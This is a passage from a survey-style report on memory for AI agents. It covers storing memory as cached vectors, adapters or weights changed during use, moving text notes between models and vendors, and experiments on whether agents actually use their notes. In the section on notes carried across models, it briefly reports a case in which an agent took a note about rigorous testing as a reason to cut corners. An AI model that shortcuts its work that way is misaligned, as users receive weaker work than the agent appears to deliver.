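### Access, training and a matching reader

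A developer who wants to use any of these methods has to reach inside the model:

| Method | Where the vectors enter | What has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Saved cache, MemDefrag | Every layer | Nothing |
| Gist tokens | Every layer | The model, once |
| Cartridges | Every layer | A new cache for each text |
| MemoryLLM, M+ | Every layer | The model, and in M+ a retriever |
| AutoCompressors | Input | The model, once |
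| ICAE | Input | An encoder, once |
| NextMem | Input | An encoder and a decoder, once |
| Memorilla | Input | A conversion module, partly for each kind of task |
| ElasticMem | Input | An adapter, an allocator and a conversion step for each task |

None of the methods in the table can be used through a service that accepts only text. Providers' prompt caching doesn't change this, because the customer still has to send the text. The companies that run these services could use any of the methods, but most of the published tests are on models with 13 billion weights or fewer. Ge and colleagues found that ICAE worked slightly better on a Llama model with 13 billion weights than on one with 7 billion, which is encouraging but only weak evidence about models many times larger.

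The vectors also work only with a matching model. Qwen3-8B's word vectors have 4,096 numbers and Qwen3-4B's have 2,560, so vectors made for one don't fit into the other. Llama-3.1-8B also uses 4,096 numbers and would accept vectors made for Qwen3-8B, but it hasn't been trained to interpret them. Memorilla's stored vectors are somewhat less tied to the main model because they come from a separate embedding model. Several language models could in principle share one store, although each would need its own conversion module, and the researchers leave that for future work. With the other methods, a developer who changes the main model has to encode everything again from the original text, so that text has to be kept as well.

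## Memory stored by changing weights during use

A fact stored in the weights takes up no room in the context window, while NextMem's fifteen vectors still take up a little. The agent also doesn't have to search for the fact, because every call uses the weights. This saves only a dozen tokens for the note about Python 3.12, but it could save many more for a long manual that an agent consults all day.

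Some of what an agent could learn is also hard to write down. If a user corrects fifty of the agent's code reviews, sometimes for tone and sometimes for what it chose to mention, a note such as "be brief and skip trivial points" captures only part of what the user wants. Including all fifty corrections in every prompt would take many tokens. Training on them might change the agent's habits directly. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about coding and reasoning, where it is hard to know which past episode to retrieve, but accepts that retrieval is the natural solution for facts today.

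### How Titans writes to its own weights

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, describe a family of language models from Google that contain a small extra network, the memory module. Its weights keep changing while the model is in use, and the rest of the model stays fixed. For each token, the update works like this:

1. Two trained matrices turn the token's vector $x_t$ into a key $k_t = x_t W_K$ and a value $v_t = x_t W_V$.
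2. The memory module $\mathcal{M}_{t-1}$, with the weights it had after the previous token, receives the key and tries to predict the value. Its error is $\ell = \lVert \mathcal{M}_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$.
3. The model computes the gradient $\nabla\ell$, which shows how the error would change with each of the module's weights. Behrouz and colleagues call this the surprise.
4. The module's weights change according to

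$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla\ell, \qquad \mathcal{M}_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{M}_{t-1} + S_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the new content and $S_{t-1}$ is what the model wrote for the previous token. The momentum term $\eta_t$ sets how much of $S_{t-1}$ carries over, $\theta_t$ is the step size, and the forgetting term $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old weights that the model erases. The model recomputes all three for each token. To read from memory, it turns the current input into a query $q_t = x_t W_Q$ and runs the module on it without updating the weights.

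Suppose the module has a single weight, which starts at 0 and multiplies the key. The key and value are both 1, $\theta = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. The gradient is −2, so the weight rises to 0.2. If the same pair comes again, the gradient is −1.6. Half of the earlier change carries over, so the update is 0.1 + 0.16 = 0.26. The old weight decays by 1% to 0.198, and adding the update brings it to 0.458. If the weight had started at 0.9, the prediction would have been nearly right, and the first update would have added only 0.02.

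According to Behrouz and colleagues, momentum helps the memory store what comes just after a surprising token. But momentum carries over earlier gradients, so by itself it reinforces the surprising token rather than the tokens that follow. Forgetting also has to be very slow, because with the forgetting rate $\alpha$ fixed at 0.01, 37% of a write would remain after 100 tokens and almost nothing after 1,000.

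In the version that did best on long texts, the model splits its input into segments. It queries the memory with each new segment, puts the results in front of the segment, and applies attention to both. It then uses the attention output to update the memory.

The models had between 170 million and 760 million weights. In one test, they had to find an item hidden in 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. On the version hardest for the competing networks, Titans scored 95.2%, and three other designs that compress the past into a fixed amount of memory scored 0%. In a separate comparison using the memory module without attention, long-context accuracy was 92.7%. It fell to 87.1% without momentum and 85.6% without forgetting.

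### Later versions and later sessions

These tests ended when the text did, so they don't show whether the model could use a fact days later. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), which proposes a rival system, tested a very small Titans memory on 10, 25 and 50 facts. Training error showed that the module had stored all of them, but it could complete only 0% to 40% of them on request. It got 45% to 85% right when given multiple-choice answers. A module this small is weak evidence about larger ones, but the result does show that a module can store a fact without being able to use it.

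Outsiders have also had trouble reproducing Titans. *Titans Revisited* (2025) notes that the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear. Results from its own version indicate that updating the memory isn't enough if the rest of the network is frozen, so adding such a module to an existing model would probably require further training. *Decision Titan* (2026) applied the design to reinforcement learning from recorded data. Its runs without momentum had a slightly lower peak, which the paper attributes to one under-trained run.

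Behrouz's group later developed ATLAS, which studies what the memory should optimize, and MIRAS, a framework that relates such memories to attention (*Memoir*, 2026). In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) then replaced the single memory module with a chain of blocks that update at different rates, so one block might change every 16 tokens and another every 1,000. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they have stored, though the model can partly recover it from the slower ones. Behrouz and colleagues report promising results for their model, Hope, on learning new languages and answering questions about new documents.

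*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) adds an offline phase. While the model is not receiving input, training transfers knowledge from fast blocks to newly activated weights in slower ones, so that it doesn't have to overwrite old knowledge. The model then generates practice data to rehearse what it has learned. If every user's model did this separately, the provider would have to store a growing set of weights for each user.

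Other groups have trained models end to end to update their weights during use. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Perplexity* that ordinary attention remained much better than one such system at finding exact details in a long text. Zhoubian and colleagues list drift and instability among the risks of writing to memory by gradient descent.

### From a document to an adapter in one pass

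A program can also store a document in a LoRA adapter without changing the model's architecture. The usual method, which Fang and colleagues use for their per-user adapters, is to generate practice questions and train an adapter on them. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to produce the adapter directly. This kind of network is called a hypernetwork because it outputs another network's weights.

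Charakorn and colleagues' hypernetwork has 309 million weights and produces adapters for Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model. The frozen model processes the document, and the hypernetwork converts the internal vectors from each layer into that layer's part of the adapter. They trained the hypernetwork on 3.2 million texts with questions, to bring the model's answers with only the adapter closer to its answers with the text in its prompt.

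Producing an adapter for a new document takes less than a second. In a test on 100 examples, training an adapter on 100 generated questions instead took over ten minutes per document and gave worse answers. The table compares both methods with the same model reading the text in its prompt. The scores measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one, scaled so that the model reading the text scores 100.

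| Test | Generated adapter | Adapter trained on 20 or 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (short passages) | 81.4 | 68.9 |
| DROP (short passages) | 65.5 | 50.4 |
| ROPES (short passages) | 90.6 | 77.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (long documents) | 85.7 | 74.5 |
| MultiFieldQA (long documents) | 48.1 | 52.8 |
| QASPER (long documents) | 53.4 | 48.0 |

The generated adapter therefore preserves much of a short passage but loses about half the score on two of the three sets of long documents. Its main advantage is that it saves memory during a call. The model needed more than 12 GB of extra memory to answer with 128,000 tokens of text in the prompt, but less than 50 MB with the adapter.

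Charakorn and colleagues also tested whether an adapter damages a model's existing knowledge. They generated one from the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and asked the model SQuAD questions without the passages. Its score fell from 0.201 to 0.096. An adapter made from an unrelated book chapter lowered the score from 0.175 to 0.126. Adapters trained the slow way did no such harm, so using an adapter doesn't in itself cause the damage. The researchers suspect that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the document, because all its training questions were. Adding unrelated questions to the training might fix this, but they did not test it.

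Later generators are more capable. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) reports clearly better answers than earlier generators, though worse than when the model has the full text. *Internalizer* (2026) produces adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. With an adapter, the model predicted the next token in a new document correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more than without it. This is easier than answering a question because the model received the correct preceding text at every step, and *Internalizer* leaves tests on real tasks for future work.

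### Updating only the slots a fact needs

Lin and colleagues at Meta tried to prevent forgetting by changing as few weights as possible. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced one ordinary layer with a pool of a million slots, each containing 1,024 trainable numbers. The model uses only a tiny fraction of the slots for each token, much as in the sparse memories of 2016.

Some slots do general work such as handling grammar, so changing them would affect everything the model writes. To avoid this, the program ranks the slots by a formula from document search. For slot $i$, the score is

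$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \ln\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

where $c(i)$ counts how often the new text uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of general text, and $b(i)$ is the number of those batches that use the slot. With 1,000 batches, the second factor is 0.1 for a slot that appears in 900 of them and 4.6 for one that appears in 9. The program updates only the highest-ranked slots.

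The main test taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, each in many different wordings, and updated 500 slots at each step. The researchers then measured how much its score had fallen on NaturalQuestions, a set of other factual questions:

| Method | Fall in score on other questions (%) |
|---|---|
| Training all weights | 89 |
| LoRA adapter | 71 |
| 500 slots per step | 11 |

The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the others. The comparison used the best optimizer for each method. With a gentler optimizer, the LoRA adapter forgot less but also learned less. An 11% loss is still large for a memory that has to last, because an agent that learned ten facts a day would reach 1,000 in just over three months.

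Existing models don't have such a pool, but Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues added one to Qwen-2.5-0.5B and reported that the model learned new facts with minimal forgetting (*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, 2026). They chose which slots to update according to how unexpected the new text was. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) used the same model, and each step changed about 1.4 million weights, compared with 9 million for LoRA and 494 million for full finetuning. Researchers have yet to show that the method works as well on much larger models.

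### A fact the model learns but can't recall

A user may tell a personal assistant a fact only once. To test whether a model can learn from that, Song and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models one LoRA training step on each of several invented access codes, then removed the text and asked for the code. The training made the right answers more likely, but each model got all 48 of its attempts wrong. In the smallest model, the probability of the right tokens roughly doubled, but a rise from 1% to 2% makes no difference if another token is still more likely.

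A stronger update to the smallest model raised recall to 72.9%, or 54.2% when the question was reworded. It also cut the model's pass rate on checks of unrelated questions from 97.9% to 9.7%.

A simple text search found the right record every time in the basic test and led to a correct answer in all 48 cases. In a harder version, where the store also contained misleading records with similar wording, the search ranked a wrong one first in all 48 cases. Song and colleagues used a basic training method, so better ones might do well on their test. They also classified 24 papers on updating models during use and related kinds of memory, most of which had not tested whether a model could later recall sparse information from a user.

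Interference also makes testing difficult. A provider can test one set of weights before release and give it to every customer. If it updated separate weights for a million users each night, it would have a million new models to test each time. Running even the 144 checks that Song and colleagues used for unrelated questions would require 144 million answers a night. Storing the adapters would be easier than testing them. Unloading an adapter restores the tested model but also removes everything the adapter has stored. Han and colleagues rate parametric memory, in which they include caches, as the hardest kind to audit or delete from.

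As of December 2026, no major assistant appears to update its weights from each user's experience. The makers of Cursor and Devin reportedly train continuously, but this improves the product for everyone rather than adapting the weights to each user. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that First Person Labs, a startup that emerged in November 2026, wants to make AI more personal than ChatGPT's memory and Claude Code's notes do. It could pursue that aim through better notes or through weights for each user, so the aim doesn't establish that a product with per-user weights exists.

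### Facts in text and skills in weights

An agent could use both forms of memory, keeping recent facts in files, where a change takes one edit, and using training for skills that stay useful for months. Skills would need fewer updates than facts, so the provider would have fewer models to test.

Some of the evidence for combining text with weight changes is indirect. When Charakorn and colleagues gave the model both an adapter and the text, it did slightly better than with the text alone on two sets of long documents, but not on short passages. The long documents didn't always fit in the model's context window, so the adapter may only have supplied information from the parts that were cut off. *vSFT* (2026) combines text and weights differently, building on hypernetworks that turn a written description into an adapter. People can store and edit the text, and create the weights only when the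 agent needs them. The agent then updates its weights in response to a supervisor's written feedback.

Experiments on memory files by Luo, Mao and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their training mainly taught a small model what to write down, so the weights stored that skill while the facts stayed in the files. But the researchers trained the model on many tasks before it was used, and every user could share the result. Coding agents already work this way when a provider trains one model to use tools and leaves each user's details in notes.

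It is less clear whether weights should also hold skills learned from a single user. Lin and colleagues hope so, but they tested only facts. Song and colleagues tried small tasks on preferences and procedures, and one training step again changed the model's probabilities without changing its behavior. The fifty corrected code reviews would make a better test. Researchers could train one copy of an agent on them, give another copy the same corrections as text, and have the user judge the next fifty reviews without knowing which copy wrote them.

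## Moving text memory between model versions, vendors and agents

Memory in weights or cached vectors is useful only while the matching model is available, and commercial models don't stay available for long. OpenAI is due to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company normally gives customers at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, three months for specialized versions such as the Codex models, and as little as two weeks for previews. If each model lasted 16 months, an agent that kept its notes for five years would use them with four successive models.

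A text file still works after a change of model because it stores characters, not tokens. Two models may split "3.12" into different tokens, but the software tokenizes the text again for every call, so the file can stay the same.

Unlike text, vectors and adapters have no neutral form. Even a successor of exactly the same size can arrange its internal numbers differently. Suppose the old model's vector for a fact is (0.9, 0.1), and the new model does the same computation with the two positions swapped. The new model would represent that fact as (0.1, 0.9), so the saved vector would represent something else. An adapter depends on the order of both a layer's inputs and its outputs. If $P$ reorders the inputs and $Q$ reorders the outputs, the old correction $AB$ has to become $P^{\top}AB\,Q$. Real models differ by much more than a reordering, so no exact conversion of this kind exists.

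Researchers have tried to learn approximate translations between models' internal representations. A developer who still has both models can run the same texts through them, collect pairs of vectors $(u_i, v_i)$, and fit a matrix $T$ that minimizes $\sum_i \lVert u_i T - v_i \rVert^2$. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Tianyu Fu and colleagues trained a network to convert one model's key-value cache and merge it into another's. Such a translator works for one pair of models, and training it requires access to the internals of both. If the original text still exists, having the new model process it again is simpler.

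### Lessons that carried over and a habit that did not

A new model may be able to open an old model's note but misunderstand it, or understand it and still work no better. "Test suite must run on Python 3.12" is hard to misread, but a new model given "Run the usual checks before committing" has no way of knowing which checks the old one usually ran. Clear advice can also be misapplied. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent took a note about rigorous testing as a reason to cut corners.

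Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, tested how well written lessons transfer between models that control a simulated robot. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra practised each of 26 tasks up to 15 times. After each attempt it rewrote a file of lessons (at most 32 KB) about the procedure, how to tell when the task was complete, and how to recover from mistakes. The researchers then gave the finished files, unchanged, to two other models. In both conditions below, the models also had a short outline of each task.

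| Model controlling the robot | Success without the lessons (%) | Success with the lessons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.8 | 13.1 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 60.8 | 81.5 |

Each figure comes from 130 attempts, so DeepSeek's model went from one success to 17. The lessons helped all three models, but Gemini with the lessons still did worse than GPT-6-Astra without them.

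The transfer was limited partly because GPT-6-Astra never wrote a lesson about closing the gripper completely to squeeze an object when lifting it, though it nearly always did this. DeepSeek's model set the gripper to roughly the object's measured width in 19% of its lifting commands, so the gripper touched the object without holding it. The lessons did not change this rate. GPT-6-Astra made this mistake in only 5% of its lifting commands, so a lesson about it was unlikely. A retired model's notes mostly cover its own mistakes, so they could leave similar gaps for its successor.

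### Whose notes work best

Kim and colleagues tested transfer in both directions between coding models. Each model wrote general lessons from tasks it had attempted, for example that a quick test is a good way to check a small fix. For every new task, the program put three lessons from other kinds of coding work into the prompt. The table shows the average share of tasks solved on three benchmarks:

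| Model doing the tasks | No lessons (%) | Another model's lessons (%) | Its own lessons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 51.5 | 51.8 from DeepSeek V3.2; 52.8 from Qwen3-Coder | 54.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.6 | 50.1 from GPT-5-mini | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 40.2 | 41.3 from GPT-5-mini | 41.3 |

Every average rose slightly. With DeepSeek's lessons, GPT-5-mini improved on one benchmark and got slightly worse on the other two, so its average gain of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance. Two of the models did best with their own lessons, which Kim and colleagues think may be because lessons contain biases specific to the model that wrote them.

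The lessons mostly taught working habits, such as inspecting the code before editing it. When lessons turned a failure into a success, advice about a particular algorithm accounted for only 5.5% of the gain. General lessons also helped more than full records of earlier commands. With three attempts per task on six benchmarks, GPT-5-mini solved 56.0% of tasks with lessons, 53.4% with the records and 52.3% with neither.

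In the grid-puzzle experiments, by contrast, unedited solutions beat notes, but the new puzzles followed the same kinds of rules as the old ones. Kim and colleagues deliberately took memories from other kinds of task, so the old commands often didn't fit the new task. Someone who changes models mid-project therefore has good reason to keep the full records as well as the lessons.

In *Spatial Memory Agent*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found larger gains on questions about pictures, such as whether a banana would fit above a microwave. Qwen3.6-27B answered 54.1% of one set correctly without notes, 63.5% with notes written by the larger Qwen3.5-122B, and 68.5% with its own. Over five sets of questions, it improved almost three-quarters as much with the larger model's notes as with its own. Both models come from Alibaba's Qwen family, so moving notes between them is more like an upgrade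 than a change of vendor.

A test across companies gave mixed results. In Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition*, a language model corrects the transcripts that speech-recognition software produces. MiniMax-M3, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote a short file of rules for each type of speech, such as to write "dollars" after an amount instead of "$" before it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then corrected transcripts with MiniMax's rules, with rules it had written itself, or with none:

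| Errors per 100 words | No rules | MiniMax's rules | Claude's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-travel queries | 6.7 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| Financial news | 6.1 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| Read speech, harder recordings | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Read speech, clean recordings | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Each row comes from only 100 utterances, so differences of a tenth or two mean little. But on financial news, Claude did clearly better with MiniMax's rules than with its own. Its own rules led it to change words that were already right. For the read speech, where the software had made few mistakes, leaving out the rules gave the best results.

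Models also did better with another model's notes than with their own in some tests in *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built notes with four published memory methods and swapped them between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. Some questions had no valid answer, for instance because they assumed something false, and the agent was supposed to decline or ask for clarification. The score weighted correct answers at 0.7 and acceptable responses to the unanswerable questions at 0.3.

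In six of the eight swaps, the model scored higher than it did without memory. In the other two, which both used a method called AgentKB, the score fell by 1.8 and 3.4 points. Qwen's model lost about as much with AgentKB notes it had written itself, so in its case the drop probably came more from the method than from the swap. With another method, MemEvolve, Qwen's model scored 38.3 with its own notes, 42.0 with none and 44.0 with DeepSeek's.

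Using notes on a different set of questions was riskier than moving them to a different model. Changing the questions lowered the score in 15 of 32 cases, although many losses were under a point.

All of these experiments transferred lessons about how to do a task. Moving a user's personal history raises a different problem. A model can usually apply a fact such as a Python version or an allergy if it receives it, so the main risk is losing the fact during the transfer.

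### Shared files for coding agents

Project instructions for coding agents are the easiest to move, because they are already in files. AGENTS.md is a Markdown file in the project's folder with no required fields. Several coding agents, including Codex, read it directly. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md instead, but a user can add a line there to import AGENTS.md. If the user writes "Test suite must run on Python 3.12" in AGENTS.md, colleagues who use different agents can get the same instruction along with the code.

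Agents don't normally load the notes another agent has written for itself. Claude Code saved Monday's fact in its own memory folder. If the user switched to Codex on Thursday, the note would still be on the disk, but Codex wouldn't use it until somebody copied the line into AGENTS.md.

Even a shared file doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. In the *Memorix* tests, the same model followed a rule in some programs but ignored it in another.

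Vendors have begun to automate copying between agents. The French news report *ChatGPT Work et Codex permettent désormais aux utilisateurs d'importer des projets* says the ChatGPT desktop app can import projects, conversations, skills and plugins from Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Cursor, and can keep the imported material up to date automatically.

With a common format, developers would not need a separate importer for each pair of products. Thamilvendhan Munirathinam's *memorywire* (2026) proposes a vendor-neutral format for memory operations. A full standard would also have to define the fields stored with each note. The line `type: project` in a Claude Code memory has a set meaning in that program, but another program might ignore it or pass it to the model as ordinary text. Agreement on such fields would help programs sort and date each other's notes, but two models could still give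 the same note different weight.

### One move from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini

Users of a chat assistant usually can't copy its memory as a folder of files. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the assistant may draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. Suppose a user has asked ChatGPT to remember that she works in Python 3.12. In an old chat she explained that she is using it only until a payments library supports 3.13, and in another she mentioned her son's nut allergy.

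To move to Claude, she can follow Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*. She pastes in a ready-made prompt instructing ChatGPT to list every stored memory and anything it has learned from past conversations. The list should include dates and use her own words where possible, without summarizing. She copies the list into a text box in Claude's settings. Claude then extracts what it identifies as the key information and saves it as separate entries, which she can review.

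ChatGPT's model generates the list using only what is in its context, and neither company's database passes to the other. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* warns that ChatGPT doesn't remember every detail from past chats and recommends saved memories for anything it should always keep in mind. The Python version will therefore probably be on the list, but the condition about the payments library may not be. Anthropic's prompt also asks ChatGPT to confirm that the list is complete, but this is weak evidence of completeness because the model can't report a detail that never reached its context.

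Claude then makes its own selection. Anthropic warns that it may drop personal details unrelated to work, so the son's allergy could be lost at this stage. The company calls the feature experimental and says some imports fail. If the user notices that something is missing, she can add it by hand.

Google offers a similar method for Gemini. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) describes the old assistant's output as a summary, so some detail is likely to be lost. But Gemini also accepts a ZIP file of the user's full chat history, and Google was still promoting both options in November (*ICYMI*, 2026).

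The ZIP file takes longer. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, it can take seven days to arrive, and the download link then works for 24 hours. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, users can import five files a day of up to 5 GB each, and processing may take another day. But the user gets her raw records. Her sentence about the payments library arrives word for word, and she can search for it or continue the old conversation. Gemini might still fail to find that sentence when she asks for help with her tests.

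In April 2026 Google did not offer these imports to work or school accounts, to people under 18, or to anyone in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Google uses imported chats to improve its services, which includes training its models. Someone who imports years of conversations gives a second company a copy of them, including everything in them about other people.

Moving between two accounts at the same company can be just as hard. OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* explains that a user can upload the exported file to a new conversation as reference material, but the old chats don't reappear in the new account.

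### What stays behind

*How to Divorce Your Chatbot*, a newsletter by Tech and Social Cohesion (2026), compares the context a chatbot accumulates to the networks that made social media hard to leave. It distinguishes the chat transcripts from the profile the assistant has built from them. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" has, since April 2025, picked out useful details from a user's chats beyond those in the list of saved memories. A user who copies only that list to another assistant would miss these details.

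A new assistant can build its own profile from the transcripts, but it may reach different conclusions or do the job less well. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. The software behind that improvement stays with OpenAI even if a user exports all her transcripts.

Permissions don't move either. If ChatGPT found a flight time by searching the user's Gmail, the new assistant needs its own access to the mailbox to do the same. Notes can also depend on tools. The note "The hook will catch the wrong Python version" is true in Claude Code if the user has set up that check, but it could mislead an agent in a program without it.

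Text stored by a vendor can also disappear when the vendor closes the product that holds it. OpenAI scheduled its store of reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026 and told developers to move the prompt text into their own code. The text was easy to copy, but developers had to do it before the deadline.

Developers who run their own store have more control, but its search index still depends on an embedding model. Vectors from different embedding models are not comparable, so a developer who switches models has to recompute them for every note. For 10,000 notes of 200 tokens each, that means processing two million tokens once. The developer may also need to adjust the search settings. Zhang and colleagues' system, for example, discards any note whose similarity to the question falls below a fixed threshold. If a new embedding model gives lower similarities overall, the same threshold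 could exclude notes that the agent needs.

Their system also gives each note a reliability score. It is a general form of TEPA's estimate, in which the developer can choose the starting score $v_0$ and how much it counts, $\lambda$:

$$v = \frac{\lambda v_0 + c}{\lambda + n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the program retrieved the note and $c$ is the number of correct answers that followed. Setting $v_0 = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 2$ gives TEPA's formula, under which a note retrieved eight times and followed by seven correct answers scores 0.8. The old model produced those seven answers, and a new one might misread the note or not need it. A developer could keep 0.8 as the new starting score, reset both counts to zero, and update the score using the new model's results.

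## What a person can learn by reading an agent's memory

A developer moving an agent's notes to a new model can first open the folder and read every line. People often call text memory transparent for this reason, but the word covers four claims. The table shows how each claim could be false for the note "Test suite must run on Python 3.12."

| Claim | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| A person can read the memory | The program stores vectors instead of words |
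| The memory is complete | The note leaves out that the rule applies only until the payments library supports 3.13 |
| The memory is true | The project moved to 3.13 last week |
| The memory influences the agent | The agent gets the version from a configuration file and would do the same without the note |

Storing memory as text ensures only that a person can read it. To check whether it is accurate or affects what the agent does, the person needs something besides the file, such as the original conversation, the project itself or a test of the agent's behaviour. A memory can pass one of these checks and fail another. In the *Memorix* tests, documentation for the wrong version of a library strongly influenced the agents even though it was incorrect for the task. A memory can also omit part of an agent's behaviour. GPT-6-Astra nearly always closed the robot's gripper fully when lifting an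 object, although none of its lessons mentioned this.

### Missing and doubtful entries

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied the memory lists of ChatGPT users. Eighty people obtained their data from OpenAI under European privacy law and donated it for research. Sixty-five of them had memory entries, 2,050 in total. A search of their messages for words such as "remember" and "store" suggests that users explicitly asked for only 4% of these entries. The model saved the rest without being asked, although the search may have missed some requests.

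The conversations behind these entries contained 22,971 user messages, so about 9% of messages led to an entry. Most of the others probably didn't need one, but a user who reads the list can't tell what the model left out. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of AI companions, similarly points out that users who open a memory store see only what it contains at that moment, not what the program discarded or whether it ever reinforced an entry.

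Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the entries came directly from what the user had told ChatGPT. This suggests that most entries were not invented, but they may still be false, since a user may be mistaken, joking or asking on behalf of somebody else. The researchers used GPT-4o to label the entries, and it labelled 52% as containing psychological information. One such entry described a user's fear of failure when making major career decisions, which even the user might find hard to confirm. The user can usually tell whether a plain fact is right, but an outsider would need to see the conversation it came from.

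People may also misunderstand what the program does with an entry. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, all in their late teens or twenties. Some thought a chatbot's memory lasted only for one conversation, and others thought the company created it by training the model on their chats. Several said they didn't know how it worked. Participants wanted to review, edit and delete memories, and to see how the chatbot used them.

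### Changing the notes to see what happens

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of memory directly in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. They call an agent faithful to its stored experience if changing that experience changes what the agent does. They tested four systems, all with frozen weights:

- ExpeL collects experience in advance, then gives the agent both successful records and general lessons.
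- Dynamic Cheatsheet updates its memory after each task.
- ReasoningBank also updates as it goes, but gives the agent only condensed notes.
- G-Memory provides a shared memory for a team of agents.

The experiments covered 13 models, from the small Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The nine sets of tasks included factual questions, mathematics, a household text game and simulated websites. Each system ran on only some of the models and tasks.

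The researchers changed raw records by deleting the contents but leaving the heading, shuffling the steps, or substituting records of unrelated tasks. They also emptied the condensed notes, corrupted parts of them, or replaced them with meaningless symbols or irrelevant remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion".

G-Memory shows the contrast clearly. It uses two kinds of raw record, examples collected in advance and records of the agents' own work. These are the results for Qwen3-235B on the household game:

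| Change to the memory | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 78.4 |
| Examples replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8 |
| Records of the agents' own work emptied | 71.6 |
| Condensed notes replaced with symbols | 77.6 |

Of the game's 134 tasks, the agents completed 41 fewer when given irrelevant examples and one fewer when given meaningless notes. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the agents' own records cut the success rate from 75.4% to 47.0%, while changes to the notes had small and inconsistent effects.

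ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet showed a similar pattern on most tasks. Zhao and colleagues also ran ExpeL with six sizes of Qwen3. Larger models completed more tasks, but they were still much more sensitive to changes in the records than to changes in the notes. Each model had written its own notes, so having a stronger model write them didn't solve the problem.

The contrast was weaker on questions that test knowledge. For instance, an agent using ExpeL and Qwen3-32B answered 62 of 100 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA correctly with its memory intact and between 63 and 65 after each change to its records or its notes, so it apparently needed neither.

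Removing all of ReasoningBank's notes lowered success on all four groups of website tasks, but corrupting them or replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols usually made little difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the presence or layout of a block of text may help the agent even when its contents don't, though they did not establish how.

### Why an agent may not use its notes

Zhao and colleagues propose that one cause is notes that are too vague or don't fit the task. They examined website tasks on which an agent succeeded without notes and failed with them. In one, a user wanted to know the refund for a cancelled order, including shipping. Without notes, the agent opened the order and correctly answered $365.42. With notes, it followed advice not to open an order whose total was already visible, and reported $2,126.32 from a different order. In other cases, the agent assumed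 that a page worked as the notes described, or stopped before checking its answer.

Another proposed cause is that the model gives more weight to other parts of its prompt. To measure this, the researchers used gradients, which show how much a small change to each token's vector would affect the model's error in predicting the output. For a section of $n$ tokens with vectors $e_i$ and prediction error $\mathcal{L}$, the score is

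$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\lVert\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_i}\right\rVert$$

In Qwen3 models of several sizes, condensed notes scored low throughout the network and raw records scored moderately. The agent's latest actions and observations scored highest in the later layers. These scores fit the behavioural results, but they measure the effect of tiny changes, which may differ from the effect of removing a whole note.

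The remaining cause is the task itself. Even a good note adds little if the model can already answer the question without it.

The notes clearly changed what the agent did in the refund example, but the main experiments mostly measured average success, which can hide such effects. If a set of notes helps with five tasks and harms five others, the average stays the same. An unchanged score therefore shows that the contents of the notes made little net difference, but the agent may still have used them on particular tasks. Some tests were also too small to detect modest effects. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, ExpeL got 53% of 100 questions right with intact notes and 47% to 56% after various changes to the notes, differences that chance could explain.

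### Predicting behaviour from a list of lessons

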